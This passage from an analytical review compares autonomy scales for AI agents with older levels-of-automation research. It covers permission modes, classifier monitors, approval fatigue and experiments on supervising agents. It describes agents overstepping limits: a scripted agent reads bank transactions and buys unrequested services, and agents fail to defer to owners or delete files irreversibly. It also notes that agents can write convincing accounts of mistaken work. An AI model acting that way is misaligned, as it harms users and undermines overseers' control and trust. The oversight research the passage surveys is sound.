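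### Are the alternatives worth their cost?

Defenders of levels can fairly reply that these methods take far more work than assigning a level, which takes minutes. If a designer considers each party in turn as the performer, with all the others as supporters, the number of ratings for each requirement is the square of the number of parties. That means four ratings for the robot and its operator. Two controllers, two pilots and a conflict program need 25, so a task with 30 requirements would take 750 ratings, and someone has to justify each one. Designers can leave out arrangements they would never use, but they have to know the work well to do so safely.

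Johnson and colleagues would answer that the analysis saves work later. Their team had nine months to prepare and avoided spending that time on software to recognise hoses or steer around obstacles. This saving is plausible for a new robot with a tight deadline, but for a small change to an existing product, the analysis could easily take more work than it saves.

The results are also hard to summarise. A regulator can write "Level 3" in a rule, but not a table of several hundred coloured cells that changes as the design develops. Reporting how many parts of a task only one party can do would partly solve this. In the hose example there are three: recognising the hose, carrying out the footsteps and checking the grasp. That number would help a buyer understand what happens when one party fails, but it would depend on how finely the analyst divided the task.

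Defenders can also say that levels have more research behind them. The National Academies committee pointed to considerable work on how levels affect workload, situation awareness and performance, and coactive design has nothing comparable to the 18 pooled experiments. But those experiments tested how people perform with different amounts of automation, not whether designers who think in levels produce better systems. Neither side has much evidence on that question beyond case histories and the opinions of experienced people.

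A direct comparison would not be very hard to arrange. Researchers could give 20 teams of engineering students the same brief for a conflict program and the same number of hours, with half the teams following the procedure from 2000 and half following coactive design. Other students could then use the 20 prototypes, with some failures included. With ten teams per method, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it were large, at about 1.3 between-team standard deviations or more. It would still be a better test than a contest in which each team chose its own method. *An evaluation of two function allocation methods*, presented at a conference in 2001, offers some precedent for comparing methods.

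That paper appears in the reading list of *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us* (2025), a review of methods that might suit new nuclear plants. The reviewers selected 123 publications from 1983 onwards and found that 112 discussed levels of automation. The others treated allocation as collaboration or joint control, mostly in work on robots. Levels therefore still dominate the literature outside driving, which the review excluded. The count shows what researchers write about, and some of the 112 may discuss levels to criticise them.

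The review reports overwhelming support for moderate automation, roughly levels 5 and 6 of the original scale. The pooled experiments had found no safe middle range, so the agreement may partly reflect authors repeating a familiar recommendation. According to the review, operators also need displays that show what an automated agent is doing and controls to redirect or correct it. These requirements are the same as observability and directability, so researchers can apparently adopt both without giving up levels.

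The proposed alternatives can also include levels of their own. Palanque's *A Groupware and Automation Design Perspective on HumanS-AutomationS Teaming*, a position paper from November 2025, recommends two frameworks for groups of people working with several automated systems. The first separately records who does each task, who has authority, who can transfer control and who is responsible for the result. This answers the old complaint that levels don't identify who is responsible. The second is a seven-step classification that runs from a human who creates the system to a system that treats the human as one object among many. Palanque gives examples of both but does not test either against older scales.

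### Could teamwork become the next single idea?

Jamieson and Skraaning warned against fixating on teamwork or trust alone. They called such ideas "nuevo-folk models", applying Dekker and Woods's insult to ideas from the critics' own side. They advised engineers to be pragmatic and to start from informed intuition where no proven tool exists.

The warning applies only partly to coactive design. Its tables can represent some of the questions that Jamieson and Skraaning found missing from research on levels, such as whether one crew member or the whole crew should deal with the automation. Each crew member gets a column, so the designer can compare the arrangements. The warning applies even less to Roth and colleagues' approach, because only one of its four activities deals with interdependence.

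The interdependence approach also has a weakness, because its tables rate people's abilities without accounting for how the design itself can reduce them. Suppose a designer asks whether a controller can back up the conflict program by spotting conflicts it misses. The controller has done this for years, so the designer colours the cell yellow, for support that makes the result more reliable. But after three quiet hours in which the program has caught every conflict, the controller may no longer be searching, and after five years the controller may have lost some of the skill.

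Johnson and colleagues do ask designers to check how each change affects the rest of the system, and they define ability in relation to a context, so a careful analyst could lower the rating. To know how far, the analyst would need evidence about how people perform after relying on automation for long periods, which research on the lumberjack effect has been trying to collect. The robot contest can't provide this evidence, because each run lasted at most 30 minutes and the operators had strong reasons to pay attention throughout.

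## How current frameworks assign levels of autonomy to AI agents

Researchers and software companies now also assign levels of autonomy to AI agents, mostly on scales less than two years old. These scales rank agents by different criteria, such as what the user does, how much of a program the AI model controls, or what a company allows an agent to do, so the same agent can rank high on one and low on another.

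"Levels of AGI", an influential 2023 forerunner by Morris and colleagues, ranks AI systems mainly by how well they perform and how many kinds of task they can do, but it also includes levels of autonomy. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such frameworks, lists level 2 as "AI as a consultant", which takes a substantial role only when a person invokes it, and level 3 as a collaborator on equal terms. According to the compendium, Morris and colleagues suggested that AI would reach higher levels of autonomy as it became more capable. Several later frameworks tie autonomy less closely to capability.

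### The user's role

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement. Each of the paper's five levels corresponds to a role for the user and requires certain controls.

| Level | User's role | What the user does | Controls required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans the work and calls on the agent for help | The agent acts only on request or with approval |
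| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can edit what the agent produces | Either side can hand over control, and both can see progress |
| 3 | Consultant | Supplies expertise and preferences while the agent leads | Ways to give detailed feedback |
| 4 | Approver | Clears obstacles and signs off consequential actions | Approval requests, with conditions the user can set |
| 5 | Observer | Watches the activity logs | An emergency off switch |

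"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" argues that capability doesn't determine the level, using the example of one agent that handles the same request at all five levels with the same model and tools. The user wants to understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At level 1, the agent suggests search terms and completes code while the user does the research. At level 2, they agree on a plan and divide the work. At level 3, the agent runs the project but asks the user which literature to explore further. At level 4, it asks only for things like login details or approval of the report's format. At level 5, it delivers a finished report by itself.

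Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from agency. Agency is the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, and it depends partly on the agent's tools. An agent that can use only a calculator has little agency, but it is highly autonomous if it runs all day without supervision.

The role names can confuse readers who know Morris and colleagues' earlier scale, because "consultant" refers to the AI in that scale and to the user in this one.

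The developer chooses the level, but Feng and colleagues would like a third party to check it. A government institute, non-profit or company would issue an "autonomy certificate" stating the highest level at which the agent can operate with a given model, set of tools and environment. The developer would have to renew the certificate after adding a tool or moving the agent to a new environment. Other developers could use certificates to assess risks or choose agents that work well together. For example, they could avoid grouping only level 1 agents, which would all wait for instructions.

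Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation" to find an agent's level. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, and if it reaches a chosen success rate, it counts as level 5. If not, a tester repeats the tasks with the agent, with the involvement typical of level 4, then level 3, and so on until it reaches that rate.

This procedure partly measures capability, which the framework is supposed to keep separate from autonomy. An incompetent agent that never consults anyone would fail the first round and receive a lower level, but it would still act alone in use. A certificate that caps autonomy needs a test of whether the agent stops and asks when it should. The proposal to record how much help the agent requests comes closer to such a test.

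### Four scales and a profile

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) rates AI agents from 0 to 5 on four properties. Autonomy is the ability to act without outside direction or control. Efficacy is how much the agent can affect the world. Goal complexity is how far the agent can break a goal into parts and balance them, and generality is how many kinds of task it can do.

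One autonomy scale for AI agents is adapted from the SAE levels for cars. An agent at level 1 automates a single task. At level 2 it automates several, but its principal, the person or group it acts for, must be ready to take control at any time. At level 3 it does most tasks but needs the principal's input on critical decisions. At level 4 it does everything in certain circumstances, and at level 5 it needs no oversight anywhere. Level 3 differs from SAE Level 3 in that the principal only has to provide input, while the driver has to take over the driving when prompted.

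Kasirzadeh and Gabriel base an agent's efficacy score on its impact and its environment. If constrained, intermediate and comprehensive impact count as 1, 2 and 3, and so do simulated, human-mediated and physical environments, every score in their grid equals impact + environment − 1, except that an agent that can only observe scores 0. A robot with very limited powers therefore scores 3 (1 + 3 − 1), as does a program with complete control of a simulation (3 + 1 − 1), although the two could pose very different risks. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe the scores as heuristics and say that the weights may need to change for particular uses.

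They then rated four systems:

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, a Go-playing program | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, chat only | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's driverless car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet have the same autonomy score, although AlphaGo can only place stones on a board and Claude can operate a computer. This is a good argument for using more than one scale. The ratings are the two researchers' judgments, and they acknowledge that they still need consistent ways to measure each property.

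Kasirzadeh and Gabriel intend their agent profiles to help developers and policymakers match oversight to the agent. An agent at autonomy level 1 might need only periodic review, while one at level 4 might need continuous monitoring and a way to override it. They want agents reassessed for each deployment, because giving the same model new tools can change its profile greatly.

### How much of the program the model controls

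*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) ranks agents by how much of a program's flow the AI model controls. The researchers all worked at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and adapted their levels from a company blog post introducing a software library for building agents.

| Level | What the model decides |
|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about the program's flow; the program just uses its output |
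| Router | Which of several prepared paths the program follows |
| Tool call | Which function to run, and with what inputs |
| Multi-step agent | What to do next, and whether to continue |
| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run |

A programmer can often find the level by reading the code. Mitchell and colleagues also use the levels to argue that developers should stop short of the last one, full autonomy. They collected statements about agents from product pages, industry surveys, case studies and news articles, and sorted them under 14 values, such as accuracy, privacy and safety. They then considered how rising autonomy affects each value. For example, an inaccurate model in a simple system gives a wrong answer, but in a multi-step agent one error can cause others. They concluded that risks grow as people give up control, and they found no clear benefit from full autonomy.

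They reached this conclusion by reasoning and did not count harms at each level. They also found that some benefits, including efficiency and help for users, grow with autonomy, so the argument depends on how those benefits compare with the risks at the final step. Their historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America and people discovered the mistake by checking other warning systems. The case shows the value of checking what a machine reports, but it provides little evidence about machines that act alone, because those computers gave a warning and left the response to people.

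The definition of the top level also varies within the paper. In the text, a fully autonomous system is one that can write and run code "beyond predefined constraints", but the table of levels includes any model that creates and executes new code. A coding agent that runs its own programs in a sealed test environment is therefore fully autonomous by the table but not by the text. If the proposed ban used the table's definition, it would cover the many coding agents that write and run code as part of their ordinary work.

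### Scoring autonomy from code

Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, also look at code, but they score five attributes separately, two for the agent's possible impact and three for oversight. They tried the method on ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for AI agents. Three researchers read each application's code, gave every attribute one of three grades and agreed on a final result.

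The last column shows how well the raters agreed before that, measured by Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

| Attribute | Lowest autonomy | Highest autonomy | Applications with the highest grade | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Anything that code can do | 8 | 0.30 |
| Environment | Limited internet access, memory and computing power | Open access to the internet and the local machine | 7 | 0.60 |
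| Orchestration | Steps fixed in advance | No set limit on interactions | 3 | 0.67 |
| Human in the loop | Always consults the user | Never consults the user | 7 | 0.65 |
| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | No logs | 0 | 0.47 |

Keeping the attributes separate is useful because an average can hide how much an application depends on the user's attention. The application GPT-Academic got the highest grade for actions, environment and orchestration, but it always consulted the user. An average would have made it look moderately autonomous.

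Overall agreement between raters was fairly good, with a kappa of 0.64, but it was poor for actions, the attribute that may matter most for risk. Cihon and colleagues explain that actions are hard to judge from the framework's settings because developers can add their own tools. Kappa can also be low when nearly every case gets the same grade, even if raters seldom disagree, and eight of the ten applications got the same grade for actions.

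The method is meant to let policymakers and developers assess many agents cheaply without running them, which also avoids the risk of harm during a test. But code doesn't show how an agent behaves in unexpected situations. The raters also could not settle whether an agent that asks for approval after every mouse click is less autonomous than one that asks only after trying several tools.

### Knowing when to hand over

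In *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025), autonomy runs from level 0, which is like hard-coding a task, to level 5, which is full autonomy in all conditions. At level 3, the agent decides when to transfer control back to a human.

*Agents of Chaos* (2026) places the working agents it studied at level 2 of this scale. They could send email, run commands on a computer and manage files without help, but could not reliably recognise when a task was beyond them or when they should defer to their owner.

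A low level on this scale therefore does not show that an agent is safe. These agents had considerable power and ranked at level 2 partly because they lacked an ability that would have made them safer. On Feng and colleagues' scale, by contrast, an agent at level 2 works closely with its user.

### Capability and permission inside companies

Several frameworks from 2026 address how large organisations decide what their own agents may do. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) comes from a large enterprise that wanted one set of rules for many uses. It has one five-level scale for what an agent can do and another for how much autonomy the company allows it. The capability level informs the permission but doesn't determine it, so a company can give a very capable agent little autonomy.

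On the capability scale, level 2 includes assistants and market forecasting tools, level 3 agents resemble junior operators, and level 5 agents resemble managers who make decisions. On the permission scale, level 3 includes AI data analysis and some coding tools, and level 4 includes advanced coding agents. The company chose five permission levels because they captured the important differences and were still practical for governance reviews.

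Other frameworks reuse Feng and colleagues' five autonomy levels. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for sorting a company's agents into risk tiers, adopts all five and calls for stricter controls at higher levels. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) adapts them to decide where in a workflow people check the agent's work, and adds five levels of agency for what the agent can access and change. The agency levels cover whether an action can be undone. If an agent deletes the only copy of a file, a manager's prior approval doesn't make the file easier to recover.

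*ASTELD* (2026) classifies eight agent platforms on six axes, including the level of autonomy and human control. On some axes, a platform can get a range instead of one value because common settings lead to different values. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, defines four "scopes" by degree of agency and autonomy to help customers choose security controls. Systems in Scope 1 can read or advise but can't change anything.

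Government publications have so far offered more guidance than rules. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* lists autonomy among the factors that give a system more agency, and refers readers to different levels of autonomy. In the UK, the DRCF, a forum of regulators, published *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026) but warned readers not to take it as an indication of current or future policy.

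### Permission modes and scores for single actions

Some products let users change an agent's autonomy without giving it a numbered level. Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, describes several permission modes, including these:

- **Manual:** the agent asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network.
- **Accept edits:** it can also edit files and run common file commands in its working folder without asking.
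- **Plan:** it researches and proposes changes, but normally can't edit the source files until the user approves the plan.
- **Auto:** a second AI model, the classifier, reviews actions in place of the user and blocks those it judges too risky.
- **Bypass permissions:** it skips nearly all checks.

Users can switch modes during a session, usually with a keystroke, and administrators can turn auto mode off for a whole organisation. Anthropic chooses the starting mode, which matters because many people never change a default. In early 2026, the default required users to approve each action. Anthropic then announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that new sessions on several plans would start in auto mode from August 14. It later extended this to interactive sessions on its other plans, with some exceptions.

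Anthropic has also measured autonomy one action at a time. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the company's researchers sampled 998,481 tool calls, the actions that agents take through software. Claude rated each call from 1 to 10 for autonomy and for risk, and the researchers averaged the ratings for groups of similar actions. Routine checks on whether a system was running averaged 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk. Moving containers of reactive chemicals in a laboratory averaged 2.9 for autonomy and 4.8 for risk.

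These examples show why a company might want to score the two separately. The scores are more useful for comparing actions than as absolute measurements, since Claude had no strict criteria for assigning them. It also couldn't see whether a person would review the result later, and it couldn't always distinguish real actions from tests.

Anthropic concluded that a model's autonomy depends on how the model behaves, how the user supervises it and how developers designed the product.

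### How the frameworks compare

| Framework | What it ranks | Scales | Who assigns the level | What the level belongs to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Human role | One | Developer, with a proposed outside check | Product, with given tools and environment |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Independence, consequences and capability | Four | The researchers, in their examples | Product as deployed |
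| Mitchell and colleagues | Control given to the model | One | Anyone who can read the code | Product |
| Cihon and colleagues | Consequences and oversight | Five | Trained raters | Product's code and settings |
| *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* | Mostly capability, including when to hand over | One | Researchers, in the published example | Agent |
| *Separating Capability from Permission* | Capability and permission | Two | The company using the agent | Agent, and what the company allows it to do |
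| Anthropic's scores | Independence and consequences | Two | An AI model | Single action |
| Anthropic's permission modes | Permission | Modes without numbers | User, administrator or default setting | Moment of use |

None of these frameworks assigns a level to an AI model by itself. Saying that a new model "is level 4" therefore leaves out most of the information needed to assign a level, such as the model's tools and how people supervise it.

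Claude Code's level of autonomy can depend heavily on the framework used. In manual mode, the user approves most actions, which fits Feng and colleagues' level 1. But the agent can also plan the work, which is more typical of their level 3 or 4. In Mitchell and colleagues' table, it is at the top level whenever it writes and runs new code, even if the user approves every command.

Auto mode is harder to place. Feng and colleagues allow the user to be another AI, but they define the user as whoever made the original request. The classifier, a second model that checks the agent's actions in auto mode, didn't make the request, so its reviews don't count as user involvement. Auto mode and bypass mode could therefore get the same level, even though bypass mode has no such check. Anthropic's modes distinguish the two, but they don't indicate how much damage an agent could do, which depends on the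 files, networks and accounts it can reach. The documentation describes isolation as a separate safeguard.

### Which older scales they cite

The frameworks differ in how much human factors research they cite. TrustX's framework is the most clearly connected to that research. It cites Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the 2000 model by Parasuraman and colleagues, the SAE levels, and Morris and colleagues. It presents the SAE levels as an example of how a scale can serve as a basis for regulation and industry practice. Its passage on this history does not mention the dispute over levels.

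Kasirzadeh and Gabriel cite the SAE levels and a 2016 review of automation taxonomies from the journal *Applied Ergonomics*, but not Sheridan and Verplank or the 2000 model. Cihon and colleagues also cite SAE, along with levels for medical robots and a US framework for unmanned systems. Feng and colleagues cite none of the older scales. The closest work they cite is a 2024 taxonomy of robot autonomy, and they also cite Morris, Mitchell and Cihon. Mitchell and colleagues cite neither the SAE levels nor the earlier human factors scales.

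Some of the older ideas have reached the field indirectly. An appendix by Cihon and colleagues reproduces a 2021 scale with successive levels at which a human must approve the AI's action, can veto it, or is told about it afterwards. These closely match levels 5 to 7 of the 2000 list. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* describes ten "levels of robot autonomy", from manual control to full automation, with the same names as Endsley and Kaber's levels from 1999.

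The reference lists of Feng, Mitchell, Cihon, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel include none of the critics from the human factors dispute, such as Dekker and Woods, Bradshaw and Johnson, or Jamieson and Skraaning. They also omit the Defense Science Board's advice to abandon levels. These researchers may have known about the objections, but they did not discuss them as objections to their own scales.

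## What the dispute implies for the AI agent frameworks

Four of the critics' objections apply to AI agents with little change. The critics argue that a single ranking hides combinations, that a level describes the machine but not the work it shares with people, that a level predicts little about how well people supervise, and that levels meant as descriptions tend to become targets. These objections apply much more strongly to some frameworks than to others.

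### Rankings that hide combinations

*An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) distinguishes four kinds of authority that an AI may have: carrying out tasks, breaking them into parts, starting them, and changing how the person and the AI work together. It merges these into five levels and matches each level to a range on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. If an AI either has or lacks each kind of authority, there are 16 combinations, and five levels can describe at most five of them exactly. For example, one agent might start a security scan every night but follow a fixed list of steps, while another might wait for a request and then plan freely. Neither agent is clearly more autonomous, and airlines found the same with autopilots and autothrottles.

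This criticism applies less to Feng and colleagues because they rank only the user's role and treat what an agent can reach separately. But the user's role also combines several things. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. Its users can edit the plan, take over the browser at any time, and approve actions that can't be undone. The first two controls are typical of level 2 and the third of level 4. Feng and colleagues could answer that lower levels also include approvals, so Magentic-UI is level 2. But then a user who only ever clicks "approve" gets the same level as one who shares the work.

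This criticism does not apply to Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's four scores or to the five attributes that Cihon and colleagues grade separately. The drawback is a shortage of data. Five attributes with three grades each allow 243 profiles, and nobody is going to test how people cope with every one. A defender can reply that a profile needs such tests only if someone uses it to choose a design.

### A coding agent on two scales

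Suppose a coding agent edits files freely but asks before it runs a command, much like Claude Code in "accept edits" mode, and the developer supervising it approves most requests. Anthropic says that users approve 97% of permission prompts. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, also from Anthropic, describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, though, because most commands may deserve approval.

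On Feng and colleagues' scale, this agent is probably at level 4, where the user is an approver, because it leads the work and the user only has to sign off on certain actions. On the 2025 scale by Mitchell and colleagues, it is at the top level, like any agent that writes and runs new code. Mitchell and colleagues think nobody should build agents at that level.

| Change | User's role (Feng) | Control given to the model (Mitchell, 2025) |
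|---|---|---|
| The company removes the approval prompts | Moves towards level 5 | Stays at the top |
| The company stops the agent from running commands | Stays the same or rises, since the agent has less to ask about | Falls to "multi-step agent" |
| The developer stops reading the prompts | Stays the same | Stays at the top |

The second change makes the agent less dangerous but can't lower its level on the first scale. The third removes most of the human oversight without changing the agent's level on either scale, so an employer can't tell from either level whether anyone is checking the commands. A defender could fairly reply that both scales rate the product's design and were never meant to record what a particular developer does.

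An interdependence analysis would start from the parts of the job and who can do each. The ratings below are illustrative.

| Part of the job | Agent | Developer | What the designer would ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Know which database holds live customer data | Can't, unless someone tells it | Can | How does the developer tell the agent, and does the prompt give a warning when a command touches that database? |
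| Judge what "run the tests" will do | Not fully reliable | Only after reading the edited files | Does the prompt show which of the files the agent has changed? |
| Choose a safe command | Not fully reliable | Not fully reliable | Can the developer amend the command, or only accept or refuse it? |
| Spot a subtle bug across 40 edited files | Not fully reliable | Not fully reliable | Can each check the other's work in a different way? |
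| Recover a deleted database | Only with a backup | Only with a backup | Should one keystroke be enough to approve the deletion? |

The row about tests shows a gap in the product's permissions. The agent can change a test file without asking, so a developer who approves "run the tests" may be approving code they have never read. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) treats code review and action approval as separate jobs, because an agent can read a secret or run a command without leaving a trace in the code change. In this example the two jobs also depend on each other, because the developer has to review the changed test file to know what running the tests will do.

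Feng and colleagues partly answer the criticism that levels leave out the shared work by specifying controls for each level. There is also some evidence that the user's role matters. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) compared an ordinary spreadsheet agent with one that split its work into steps the user could inspect and change. With the second agent, the 16 participants caught errors that a review of the finished work would have missed. Taking part in the work instead of reviewing it afterwards is roughly a move down the scale, so this small study supports the scale's defenders.

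But how well people supervise an agent can also vary a lot when their role stays the same. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked 12 people to judge whether an agent's finished answer was correct, using three kinds of summary. The level would be the same in all three cases, but participants found errors most often with a summary based on the task's specification and least often with a flowchart of what the agent had done.

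### What supervisors catch

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested oversight more directly. 113 US residents from outside the software industry supervised a scripted agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven actions were necessary for the assigned tasks, and seven were overreach, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass.

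One group approved or refused every action. In another group, an AI model reviewed the actions and referred ten of them to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach. The last group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

| | Approve every action | Model review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
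| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when the agent asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People who saw every action still allowed two in five cases of overreach. The group with rules did worst, mainly because its members set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask" and then approved most of the agent's requests. Participants in all three groups felt about equally in control.

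The rule-writers' approval rate is high partly because of selection. Someone who had chosen "never" for private data, for example, had no such requests left to refuse. But selection can't explain why the group also blocked less overreach overall. Some of the "overreach" may have been welcome, since nearly everyone approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight. Without that action, the approval rates are 32%, 40% and 61%, and their order doesn't change.

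The experiment has other limits. Yan recruited some of the rule-writers separately, without random assignment, and the difference between that group and the model-review group was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. No real money or data was at stake. Real supervision could easily go worse, because more than a third of the actions in the experiment were overreach, while a real agent may behave well for days before it does something wrong.

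Approving every action comes closest to level 1 on Feng and colleagues' scale, and the other two arrangements come closest to level 4. The level predicts which group gets the most prompts, but it predicts protection less well. The two level 4 arrangements differed by 14 percentage points in the share of overreach they blocked, while one of them, model review, blocked only 6 points less than approving every action. The groups were small, so both gaps are uncertain.

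Better displays may not solve the problem. In their last study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues gave 12 people an interface that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors 0.65 standard deviations faster, but their accuracy improved by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance in such a small study. When they missed an error, they were 0.85 standard deviations more confident than before that the agent was right. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had followed a "reasonable" process.

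### What changes with experience

Experiments that last an hour or less can't show how people supervise an agent after months of use. Anthropic's study of autonomy in practice has data on this from Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. They did so in about 9% of turns (the stretches of work between the agent's starting and stopping), compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times.

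Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, and counting approvals would not reveal such a shift. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) also found that developers' oversight involves more than a single act of approval, since it starts when they configure the agent and plan the work.

But people can interrupt without having caught a dangerous mistake. In the sample, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. People who stay for 750 sessions probably also differ from those who give up, and they may attempt harder tasks. Above all, the data can't show how many errors went unnoticed.

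The agent's behaviour also affects how much people supervise it. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. But in a separate sample from other companies' software, a person seemed to be involved in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks and only 67% on complex ones. Anthropic warns that these estimates, which Claude made, tend to overstate human involvement.

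Anthropic's findings on Claude Code's auto mode, which uses an AI reviewer, are the most awkward for scales that count human approvals. The company compared auto mode with what developers actually approve when they click through prompts, and reported that it matched or outperformed them in internal attack tests, outside penetration tests and real sessions. Anthropic has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions, and attentive human reviewers might have done better than typical ones. But if the result holds, these scales would rate the safer arrangement as more autonomous.

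This charge mainly affects frameworks that treat a person's presence as a measure of control, including Feng and colleagues' roles, the human-in-the-loop grade that Cihon and colleagues use, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's autonomy score. It doesn't apply to the scale of how much of a program the model controls, because that scale doesn't cover oversight. Feng and colleagues anticipated the problem and list "meaningless rubber stamping" as an open question at level 4. But the certificate they propose would still cover the agent's behavior, and an agent can ask at all the right moments while its user approves every request.

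### How far the lessons of cockpits and control rooms apply

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Bainbridge's argument to agents. They argue that using agents erodes the attention and skill needed to supervise them, and that accounts of the user's changing role leave out the mental demands of each role. An approver has to judge each step as an expert would, while keeping track of the plan, the current state and everything the agent has already done. They cite research in which experienced developers took shortcuts, such as treating an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do.

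The position paper draws much of its evidence from chatbots, essay writing and users' own accounts, and it doesn't follow people through months of supervising agents. The older research on pilots and plant operators fills some of that gap, but agents differ from the systems they supervised in ways that affect which findings carry over.

A pilot may have seconds to take over from the automation, while a developer can often stop an AI agent and restore an earlier version of the code. Anthropic judged only 0.8% of the actions in its sample to be irreversible. Slow takeovers therefore matter less for most agents than for aircraft, and failing to notice a mistake matters more.

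The automation in the pooled experiments broke down completely, but an agent that has misunderstood its task usually keeps working and produces something plausible. That makes the studies of missed conflicts and of silent failures in cars more relevant to agents than the nine experiments on breakdowns. An agent can also write a convincing account of its mistaken work.

Agent users seldom have the training of a licensed operator, so they may be worse at supervising. But they may have an advantage in software, where they can run tests. Anthropic notes that checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take much more effort, so results from coding may make supervision look easier than it will be elsewhere.

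The general finding that people notice less when they take less part in the work probably applies to people who use agents. Without new tests, we can't assume that the size of the effect or the boundary between analysing and deciding is the same. Experienced users describe something like the out-of-the-loop problem. *Hedwig* (2026) surveyed 21 of them, and 13 worried about subtle bugs that pass review and 12 about losing their understanding of their own code. Yet 11 preferred the agent to check in only at key milestones. Like the nuclear operators' complaints, these survey answers aren't measurements of performance.

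### When a description becomes a target

The Defense Science Board found that military planners had treated a vocabulary for describing levels of automation as a series of steps to advance through. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* could be misused in the same way, because it presents its levels as a basis for modelling "gradual authority redistribution from human-centered methods to AI-first orchestration". A manager could easily read that as a recommendation to move from each level to the next.

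Feng and colleagues state that more autonomy doesn't make a better agent, and their certificate sets a maximum level, so a company doesn't get a better certificate by making its agent more autonomous. But the maximum also gives companies a reason to seek a lower level, which they can get by adding approval prompts. These prompts are easy to add, and people may click through them without reading. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* creates a similar incentive by setting stricter controls at higher levels.

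Measures of autonomy can become targets even without numbered levels. Anthropic reported that the longest turns in Claude Code grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 in about three months, though it called turn length an imperfect proxy for autonomy. It also said that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, and called this a "deployment overhang", which makes unused autonomy sound like waste.

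For now, this charge is a warning based on military experience. Defenders of the scales can point out that nobody has documented an agent project that failed because its managers were trying to reach a higher level, but the scales are so new that there has been little time for such a case to appear.

### One researcher and dozens of agents

Most levels of automation are defined for one person and one machine. In September 2026, dozens of Claude agents under one researcher produced the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) reports that the agents wrote 13 million lines in 11 days in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. That averages about 820 lines a minute, day and night, so the researcher can't have read more than a small fraction of them.

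Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes Claude as working "largely autonomously", while the November account says the project relied on a researcher's direction. Both can be true, because the agents could have chosen the steps while the researcher directed the project. A single level of automation would have to leave out either the agents' autonomy or the researcher's direction.

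The user on Feng and colleagues' scale can be another AI, so each link in a team of agents can have its own level. In a follow-up experiment by Martin and colleagues, 1,000 agents reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours with no researcher steering them. A lead agent divided the work among 999 helpers, which had instructions to ask it about unclear tasks. A helper might count as level 3 in relation to the lead, which acted as its user. The lead worked close to level 5, since it received only automatic reminders of the time remaining. So 999 of the 1,000 agents could have a middle level even though no person was directing any of them.

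In that run, each agent worked in an isolated environment without internet access, a classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, a separate monitor reviewed the team's actions, and Lean checked the proof. None of these safeguards was a user role, so a certificate that gave only the agents' levels would omit them.

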